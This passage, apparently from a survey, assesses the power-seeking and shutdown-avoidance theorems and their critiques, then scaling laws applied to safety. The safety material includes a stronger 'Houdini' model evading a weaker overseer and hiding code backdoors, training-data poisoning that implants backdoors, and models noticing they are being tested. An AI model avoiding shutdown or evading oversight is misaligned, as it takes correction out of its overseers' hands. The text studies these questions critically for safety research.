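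To find what a policy is worth, multiply each state's entry by its reward and add up the results. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there, whatever it turns out to want. Turner and colleagues use this set to define how much power a state gives:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

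Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so V* is R/(1 − γ) and its power is the average value of R, 0.5. An agent that can move between two states and stay in either settles in the one with the higher reward, so its power is the average of the higher of two random numbers, 0.67. If the agent can stay in the first state but must return to it after one step in the second, it can visit the second at most every other step, and its power in the first is 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

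These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state gives the agent the most power. So Turner and colleagues claim only that one state gives more power than another under most ways of reassigning the rewards, not under every distribution.

### Exchanging rewards among states

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room, where it can stay forever at either the north or the south end. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the state where it ends up matters. The three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives six possible reward assignments.

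| Shutdown | North end | South end | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

Four of the six favour the room. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take any reward function, list every version made by moving its rewards among the states, and compare two actions across the list. An action tends to be optimal if, in every such list, at least as many versions favour it as favour the other action. The same definition works for a probability distribution over reward functions.

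The proof relies on exchanging rewards between states. For example, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and the north end turns each of the top two rows into a row that favours the room. In general, one set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of another if exchanging certain pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. Here the exchange turns "stay shut down forever" into "stay at the north end forever", which the room allows. If a reward function favours the smaller set of options, its exchanged version favours the larger set. No two reward functions have the same exchanged version, so a majority of them can never favour the smaller set.

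Turner and colleagues prove three main results this way.

- If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state gives at least as much power under most distributions.
- If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the first action tends to be optimal and tends to lead to more power. This requires that the agent can get to the states involved only by taking one of the two actions.
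- An agent that maximizes its average reward tends to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes, if the larger contains a copy of the smaller and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes.

The first two results hold for every discount factor, but few environments have the near-perfect symmetry they require. The third applies more widely because it does not depend on what happens along the way. If one corridor leads to two rooms and another leads to a third room just like them, an agent that cannot turn back will tend to choose the first corridor.

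The result about shutdown follows from the third theorem. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that maximizes average reward tends not to end up in any particular state if it could settle in others. Shutting down would prevent it from reaching those others, so it tends to avoid shutdown. Suppose that in the video game Pac-Man, a ghost will kill the player if it steps left. All other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes, so most reward functions favour those directions, even though few of these functions resemble the game's own score.

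The same reasoning can predict harmless behaviour. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because breaking it removes options. The result about single states covers only where agents end up, so a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still stop there for a while.

### Power as a detour

Power-seeking does not follow from the definition of an optimal policy, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample. The following example has the same numbers as theirs. Three towns lie along a one-way road, and a very patient agent can join the road at the first town or the second. It can settle in any town it reaches. If the towns' rewards are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, joining at the first town gives the agent a power of 0.75, because it can choose the best of three towns. Joining at the second gives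 it only 0.67, because it can choose from only two. But the agent should join at the first town only if it wants to settle there, which happens one time in three. Otherwise it reaches its preferred town sooner by joining at the second.

POWER is an average over reward functions, so a few large gains can raise it. The claim about most reward functions depends only on how many of them favour each action. The theorems give conditions under which the two agree, and those conditions could have failed in an interesting case.

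### Retargetable decision-makers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent finds the best policy. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a permutation that turns every parameter for which it favours A into one for which it favours B. If n permutations do this, and the resulting parameters are all different, then the procedure favours B for at least n times as many permuted versions of the parameter as it favours A.

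In the room example, n is 2, because the reward for shutdown can change places with the reward for either end. n measures the strength of the tendency, which the earlier theorems did not. The result doesn't depend on the agent's skill at maximizing reward. An agent that always chose the end state with the lowest reward would also enter the room in four of the six cases. An agent that picked one of the three end states at random would enter the room two-thirds of the time, whatever its rewards. By this standard the random agent "tends to seek power", although it has no preference for power or anything else. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always shuts down, because it isn't retargetable.

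Turner and Tadepalli's longest example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords and other items. If the reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, an agent that maximizes reward leaves the first room under most reward functions, because far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it.

A learning algorithm might not find the best screen, so Turner and Tadepalli next ask what it can be retargeted to do. Suppose an algorithm can find a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away, and the reward depends on which items the player has at the end. If training produces an agent that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, or the agent would have gone to get the sword. Swapping the two rewards would then make training produce an agent that leaves the room.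 DQN, an early method for learning to play video games, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect retargetability, and with it the tendency to seek power, to increase as algorithms get better at exploring.

A user of the theorem must also choose what the permutations act on, and this choice can reverse the prediction. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards belong to final outcomes, most reward functions favour climbing down, because survival makes many outcomes possible. If rewards belong to the moves themselves, four of the five moves lead to death, and the agent chooses one of them four times in five. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying and less useful, because people want AI systems that can bring about different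 results.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, change the set of reward functions instead, because developers don't pick an agent's goal at random from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function, for which its behaviour in training is optimal. They call the set of such functions the *training-compatible goal set*, and assume that the agent's goal is a random member of it.

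The game CoinRun shows how the set of goals consistent with an agent's training can include more than one kind. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so its behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the trained agent is in an unfamiliar state from which it can't return to any state it visited in training, and it can either shut down or carry on. Training has placed no limits on the rewards of the states ahead, so swapping those rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another. The retargetability theorem then applies within the smaller set of training-compatible goals.

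Krakovna and Kramar also treat shutdown differently. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that has shut down keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward. In theirs, it collects that reward once. Let V be the discounted number of visits that the agent can make to some other state. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can reach the state at step k and stay there, then

V = 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − 0.9)

This is greater than 1 for any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps. Since rewards can't be negative in this model, shutdown is optimal only if its reward is higher than that of every such state. If we then swap the rewards of shutdown and one of these states, the agent does better by carrying on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 91 percent for ten states.

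The result depends heavily on the premises about rewards. Suppose the agent can either shut down or immediately enter a single state and stay there, again with γ at 0.9 and rewards evenly spread between 0 and 1. The formula guarantees only that at least half the goals favour carrying on, but the true share is 95 percent, because the agent receives the shutdown reward once and the other state's reward at every step, for a discounted total of ten times that reward. If every state instead had a reward of −1, carrying on would total −10 and shutting down −1, so the agent would shut down immediately. Krakovna and Kramar list the nonnegative rewards, the high discount factor and the complete break with training among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

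### Ten harmless end states

If the first example had ten harmless end states instead of the shutdown state, and the room kept its two ends, there would be twelve end states. If their rewards are all different, each is equally likely to have the highest. The agent would therefore choose one of the harmless states with a probability of 10/12, or 83 percent.

Thorstad uses a construction like this to challenge the *durability* of the threat that Turner and colleagues describe. He imagines Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state represents something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who accepts this conclusion has an easy way to make agents safe. One could object that a sophisticated agent would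 see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but this means rejecting the reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive, which also relied on counting states regardless of how similar they were.

Turner replies to a related objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. A critic could claim that a state is really a million states that look alike to us, and so make the theorems favour whichever action leads there. Turner once found this convincing, but now answers that the agent's design and the dynamics of its task determine which states exist. For example, Pac-Man's program determines which positions in the game count as different.

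This is a good answer to someone who changes the diagram without changing the environment it represents. It is less effective against Thorstad, who proposes to change the agent's environment. If engineers built Dreamland, its states would be real, and the theorems would apply to them.

Both sides need to ask which rewards can vary separately. If the agent's goal must give all ten harmless states the same reward, only three separate rewards remain, and the agent chooses the harmless states one time in three. If the room's two ends must also share a reward, it chooses the harmless states half the time. An agent that cares about keys and swords gives the same reward to every screen that shows the same items, however many there are. The number of states is a good guide to what an agent will choose only if its goal can treat each state differently, and the theorems don't establish which agents'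 goals can.

### Two further challenges

Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*. An argument that AI will disempower humanity must first give a reason to expect agents to pursue that much power. Shutdown avoidance is a later step, which answers the objection that people could switch such an agent off. An agent with a lot of power in Turner and colleagues' sense is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be benign, such as saving the whales.

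Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they don't yet understand when, or whether, seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone. *The Veto Variable* tries to supply the missing step without counting goals. If an agent regards its goal as settled, the possibility that people will override it lowers its chances of achieving that goal, so it has a reason to make an override less likely. The paper leaves open whether the agent would do so by removing people, influencing them or making itself indispensable, and concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Thorstad's objection to using the theorems to predict catastrophe therefore stands. The result about shutdown still matters to a developer who plans to correct an agent's mistakes by switching it off.

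Thorstad's remaining challenge is that permutations are *motivationally inert*, meaning an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most permutations favour some crime, but that doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, an agent that has learned to prefer shutdown to harming people isn't lucky to have that preference just because most permutations of its rewards would remove it.

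Turner and colleagues had already noted that some permutations are more likely than others in practice, since designers try to specify good reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar have the strongest reply, because they permute only the rewards that training left open. However, training may influence an agent's goals in new situations without fully determining them. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but it was a simple one that applied to every level. If its goal had been drawn at random from all the reward functions that fit its training, it would have preferred some arbitrary set of unfamiliar screens. CoinRun therefore supports Krakovna and Kramar's claim that training leaves goals open, but counts against their assumption that the choice among those goals is random.

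### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to extend to trained policies, which are rarely optimal. But an appendix to their paper describes a case where an agent's skill changes which way it tends to go. Going left leads to two end states and going right leads to three, but two of the three require the agent to find one exact action among an astronomical number. If the rewards are independent and have the same distribution, a perfect agent goes right three times in five. An agent that can't find those two actions knows how to reach two end states on the left and one on the right, so it goes left two times in three. We therefore have to count the outcomes a real agent knows how to reach to predict what it will do.

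It is also unclear whether a trained agent pursues reward at all. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that reward changes a network during training, but that this doesn't guarantee the network will try to get reward in new situations.

Turner himself came to doubt that the theorems are much of a guide to AI risk. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) had written that they suggest a very intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. He predicted that most formal objectives would give such an agent an incentive to take over the world. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He blamed the widespread idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize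 reward. In a footnote, he listed both of his papers on the theorems as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments".

The essay illustrates the problem with a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Networks trained this way generalize to new problems, even though there are 100 million four-digit addition problems and nearly every function that fits the 992 examples gives wrong answers to most of the others. Counting functions would wrongly predict that the network fails on new problems, because it gives every function equal weight, while training favours some over others.

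This is a serious problem for Krakovna and Kramar's random draw, which also includes everything that fits the training data. It matters less for the theorem about retargetability, which is true of any procedure that meets its condition. Turner and Tadepalli suggested that advanced agents may plan toward goals they represent internally, and that training on a different reward would give them different goals. If that is right, the training process could be retargetable even if no agent cared about reward. Turner's essay sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and lists the use of AI agents for large projects among the dangers he still takes seriously. But even for such agents, the theorem only compares numbers of reward functions, which developers don't choose at random.

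### What a test would look like

An experiment could check whether a learning algorithm behaves as the theorems imply. Researchers would build a small maze with one shutdown state and n other end states, give each end state a random reward, train an agent, and repeat this many times. A capable learner trained to maximize long-run reward should avoid shutdown in n/(n + 1) of the runs, which is 50 percent for one other end state, 67 percent for two and 91 percent for ten. A learner that explores badly should avoid shutdown less often, because it won't find some of the end states. If the ten other end states all shared one random reward, the rate should fall to 50 percent.

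Observations that language models sometimes avoid shutdown don't test the theorems in this way, because a single rate can't show whether avoidance increases with the number of outcomes that staying on makes possible. *The Veto Variable* cites POWERplay, a software toolkit that measures power-seeking incentives in reinforcement learning environments, including grids with several agents. An incentive depends on the environment and on the rewards the agent might have, so measuring it doesn't show whether training produces agents that act on it. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open question whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as a cost.

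For a language model, the experimenters would also have to vary the reward used in training. Changing only the instructions would instead test whether the trained model can be directed toward different outcomes. That could still be informative, since a model that follows instructions is a decision procedure with the instruction as its parameter. But the permutations would then act on requests, and people make some requests far more often than others.

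### A theorem that became a schema

Turner and colleagues' original result is a theorem with fixed premises. It passes steps 1 and 2, and the one-way road example shows that its claim about power isn't true by definition. But someone who applies it to a new environment can only check whether one set of options contains a copy of another. If it doesn't, as in most environments with irregular chance events, the theorem doesn't apply.

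To use Turner and Tadepalli's version, one has to specify the decision procedure, its parameter, the permutations and the two sets of outcomes. The original theorem is the special case in which the procedure finds an optimal policy and n is 1. This version passes step 3. Applying it to Montezuma's Revenge takes knowledge of how well an algorithm explores, while applying it to shutdown after training takes a calculation of discounted visits and a view about what training leaves open, and the work for one doesn't help with the other. At step 4, the ratio n/(n + 1) doesn't appear in the premises. Krakovna and Kramar also satisfy step 6, since they wrote their own version and calculated with it. *The Veto Variable* cites all three papers, but only to support an argument that doesn't depend on them.

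People can fill in the blanks in too many ways, as they could with f = ma if they chose the force after seeing the motion. The theorem favours survival in Montezuma's Revenge if we permute the rewards of outcomes, but death if we permute the rewards of moves. It also favours the room or the harmless states depending on how many of them have their own reward. Physicists can check a proposed force against accepted ones, but alignment researchers have no such standard for which permutations are realistic. They would need an account of how training produces goals, and Turner and colleagues' model does not include training. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney similarly argues that theorems resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence.

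As of December 2026, retargetability has the form of a schema but stops at step 5. If a trained agent shut down willingly, someone defending retargetability could conclude that the agent's training wasn't retargetable, that it didn't know about the other outcomes, or that its goal treated them all alike. Any of these could be correct, and in a small environment researchers could tell them apart with an experiment like the one with the maze. For a language model, they would first have to say which other goals its training could easily have produced.

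## Scaling laws in safety research

The power-seeking theorems leave out training. Scaling laws describe what training produces, with formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power spent on it. Developers use them to plan training runs that they can afford only once. Safety researchers have begun to fit similar formulas to oversight, errors and poisoning. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

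L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads in training. (D and β here are unrelated to the divergence and penalty weight in earlier formulas.) L is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14 percent.

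E is the loss of an ideal model, which isn't zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because its training data is finite. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to measured losses.

### The best model size for a budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of these produce the prediction and four work out how to adjust the parameters. The compute C is therefore about 6ND, and on a fixed budget a larger model has to read less. Substituting C/(6N) for D and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

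αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best size, one percent more parameters would reduce the loss as much as one percent more data. Solving for N gives

N = G(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

### How the constants and the advice changed

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that model size, N, should grow like C^0.73, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data. Many developers roughly followed this rule, training larger and larger models on about 300 billion tokens.

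Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow about equally. They attributed the earlier result mainly to the learning rate, which developers lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than those of runs planned to end at that point. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

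But their fitted constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The original margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The table applies both sets of constants to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations.

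| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best N | Best D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion |

The corrected constants agree with the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built, which they chose with the help of two other methods. But E is supposed to be a property of the text, and the correction changed it by 0.12 nats. That is more than four times the difference in loss that the new fit predicts between models of Gopher's and Chinchilla's sizes.

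The five-constant form is still standard, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), for example, uses it. Kaplan and colleagues used a different form, which had no E and raised the sum of the size and data terms to a power, so that the two terms interacted. *Skaling* (2026) brings back a similar interaction. On one collection of training runs, this cut the error in extrapolating to larger models to a third of its previous value, although R² rose only from 0.995 to 0.998. A nearly perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that the form is right.

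### Rewriting the formula for new cases

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that every token is new. When text runs out, developers train on it repeatedly, and *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) uses a version of the formula for this case, with effective quantities N′ and D′ in place of N and D. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who studied repeated text in 2023, assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If a model reads U different tokens once and then R more times,

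D′ = U + U R*(1 − exp(−R/R*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates that R*, the constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value for training, is about 15. By that estimate, four passes through a text are equivalent to one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) similarly modelled the accuracy lost by storing each parameter in fewer bits as a loss of parameters. They replaced the parameter count N with N(1 − exp(−P/γ)), where P is the precision in bits and γ is a fitted constant.

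Reinforcement learning needs a different curve because the share of problems that a model solves can't exceed 100 percent. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted that share with an S-shaped function of compute that levels off at a ceiling. The function has no terms in common with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

In other cases, researchers only refit the constants. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) did so for models that generate text by a different process, called diffusion. The exponents were similar, but the best amount of data for a given budget was 2.2 to 6.7 times larger.

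### Theories of the exponents

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed a geometric theory in which the data lie on a d-dimensional surface that the model divides into about N pieces. The width of each piece is proportional to N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation within each piece has an error proportional to the width squared, and the loss is proportional to the square of that error, so α = 4/d. The corrected α implies 11 or 12 dimensions, while the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 implies 53. Like resistance in Ohm's law, d has to be measured separately, because if it is calculated from α, the theory is true by definition.

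Eric Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that the kth most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the n most common skills fails on the rest, whose total frequency is proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for size is α. If every skill also takes the same number of examples, the rarest skill a model can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n grows like D^(1/(1+α)) and

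β = α/(1 + α)

This prediction links two exponents that researchers had fitted separately. With Hoffmann and colleagues' α, it gives a β of 0.25, not far from their 0.285. With the corrected α, it gives 0.26, but the corrected β is 0.366 (standard error 0.02). The corrected fit therefore makes this simple version of the theory look worse.

### Laws stated in compute

If developers always choose the best model size for their compute C, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the corrected constants the exponent is −0.18, so ten times the compute reduces that part by about a third. But the constants apply to one training method, and methods improve, so a law stated in terms of compute should include the date it applies to. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.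 At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later.

This has begun to affect regulation. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law on frontier AI, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

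One could keep the law and multiply C by an efficiency factor that grows each year, but that works only if an improvement helps equally at every scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and suggests that some improvements show their value only at that scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. No single factor can represent such a method, because the method changes how fast the loss falls as well as where it starts.

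### Oversight and the capability gap

In scalable oversight, a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this as a game between a Guard and a stronger "Houdini" that tries to get past it. They gave each model an Elo score, the rating system used in chess, for each role. The Guard wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

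where G and H are the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model that direct preference optimization uses, in different units. A player who is 400 points ahead wins ten times for every loss.

Engels and colleagues then related skill in each game to general capability, as scored by a public chatbot ranking. They assumed that skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. Skill in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. For four games closer to real oversight, they used the fitted lines to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general score is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

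| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly | 9.4% |

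The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis wrote working backdoors more often but did not hide them better, so the line for that game partly measures programming skill.

These estimates allow for several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the final Houdini is g points ahead of the first Guard in general capability and h points ahead in the game, and both lines have a slope of 1. With n equal steps, the Houdini's lead at each step is h − g + g/n. Oversight succeeds overall only if every step succeeds. If h is 300 and g is 500, the chance of this is 15 percent with one step, 18 percent with two and 16 percent with three. If h is still 300 but g is 1,500, the chances are 15, 87 and 95 percent.

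A larger gap in general capability makes oversight easier here because h stays the same. A Houdini with only the first Guard's general capability would be 1,200 points behind that Guard in the game, so the early steps are nearly certain to succeed. Few people would have guessed this from the Elo formula. But Engels and colleagues ran only single steps, with models they had told to deceive. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model that passes one step can be trusted in the next.

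### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the average squared error that comes from variance. If an agent's code passes a test in 70 percent of runs, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.30. Of this, 0.09 is bias² and 0.21 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7.

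In experiments with science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues fit separate power laws to bias² and variance. As models grow, whichever term falls more slowly eventually makes up most of the error. Suppose the two are equal at 1 billion parameters, and bias² falls like N^−0.5 while variance falls like N^−0.3, where N is the number of parameters. At 32 billion parameters, the total error is 73 percent lower, but the share due to variance has risen from a half to two-thirds. A model can therefore become more reliable while also becoming more "incoherent", in the sense that variance accounts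 for more of its remaining error.

Measured incoherence can also rise simply because of how it is calculated. With the scoring in the programming example, the incoherence on a single test always equals the pass rate, so when an agent's pass rate improves from 30 to 70 percent, its incoherence rises from 0.3 to 0.7. This doesn't explain the result about longer runs, because on the programming tasks, runs with more actions were more incoherent even though their average scores were similar.

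Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they measure bias and variance, which don't directly show whether a model is pursuing a bad goal. For example, a model that misremembers the same date every time has high bias but no bad goal. High variance doesn't rule out a bad goal either, since a model could pursue one in only half its runs.

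### Poisoning and misalignment scores

An attacker who adds malicious documents to a model's training data may be able to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of malicious documents needed hardly changed. The largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest, so for documents of the same length the share needed fell about 43-fold. A defender who guards only against poison above a fixed percentage would therefore become less safe as datasets grow.

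Newer Anthropic figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show automated misalignment scores falling as the underlying models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cautioned that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this trend. Four models are also too few to establish a formula.

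### Failures of extrapolation

A developer who can predict a model's loss may still not know what the model can do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the loss before any reinforcement learning. Measured on OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. But Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and that he doesn't know which will appear next.

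Replying to him, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports his comparison of loss with a capability index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

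A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

The choice of metric can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model's loss on each is 1 nat at 100 million parameters and falls by 55 percent with every tenfold increase in size. The chance of getting the whole answer right is exp(−10 × loss), which is 0.005 percent at 100 million parameters, 1 percent at 1 billion, 13 percent at 10 billion and 40 percent at 100 billion. If the score counts only complete answers, the ability seems to appear suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps arise this way. The jump can still matter in practice, because a program with one wrong token may not run, but a researcher can anticipate it by tracking the loss per token on that task.

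Trends can also reverse. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. When Jason Wei and colleagues tested a model trained with more compute, performance was still getting worse on only four of them. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given wrong predictions for the other seven, but the recovery on those seven didn't mean that the remaining four would recover too.

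### Verdicts on the scaling laws

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula passes step 1. At step 2, anyone can count parameters and tokens, but the loss depends on the test text and on how a program splits it into tokens, so the constants are meaningless unless both are specified. The formula does well at step 5, because training Chinchilla was an expensive test that it could have failed. When the earlier advice turned out to be wrong, researchers blamed the learning rate schedule and kept the power laws, much as astronomers kept f = ma. The formula passes step 6 easily.

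Steps 3 and 4 are harder to judge. The formula for repeated text is a real specialization, since it requires a premise about what rereading is worth, and the best model size is a derived result. But both depend on constants that researchers must remeasure for each new training method. The form is also very flexible, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a version for any number of inputs k, with 2k + 1 constants to fit. As of December 2026, the pretraining law is a fitted regularity that people have begun to use as a schema. A theory that predicted α and β from separate measurements of the data would settle the matter.

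The laws about safety are also fitted regularities, and they don't share a form. Skill at oversight follows a straight line between two plateaus, the split of errors depends on two power laws, and the number of poisoned documents is nearly constant. Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves rise and then fall with distance from the starting policy. Only the law for errors uses the power laws of pretraining. The oversight law comes closest to a schema, because one can combine the Elo formula with different lines and derive how many steps to use, but nobody has tested those derivations on a real chain of models. All these studies measure something at several scales and fit a curve, but a researcher studying a new quantity still has to learn from the data which curve fits.

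## Hypotheses that trained systems converge on the same representations

Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size, but models with the same loss could still work very differently inside. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that people and machines learn similar concepts.

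### Comparing two representations

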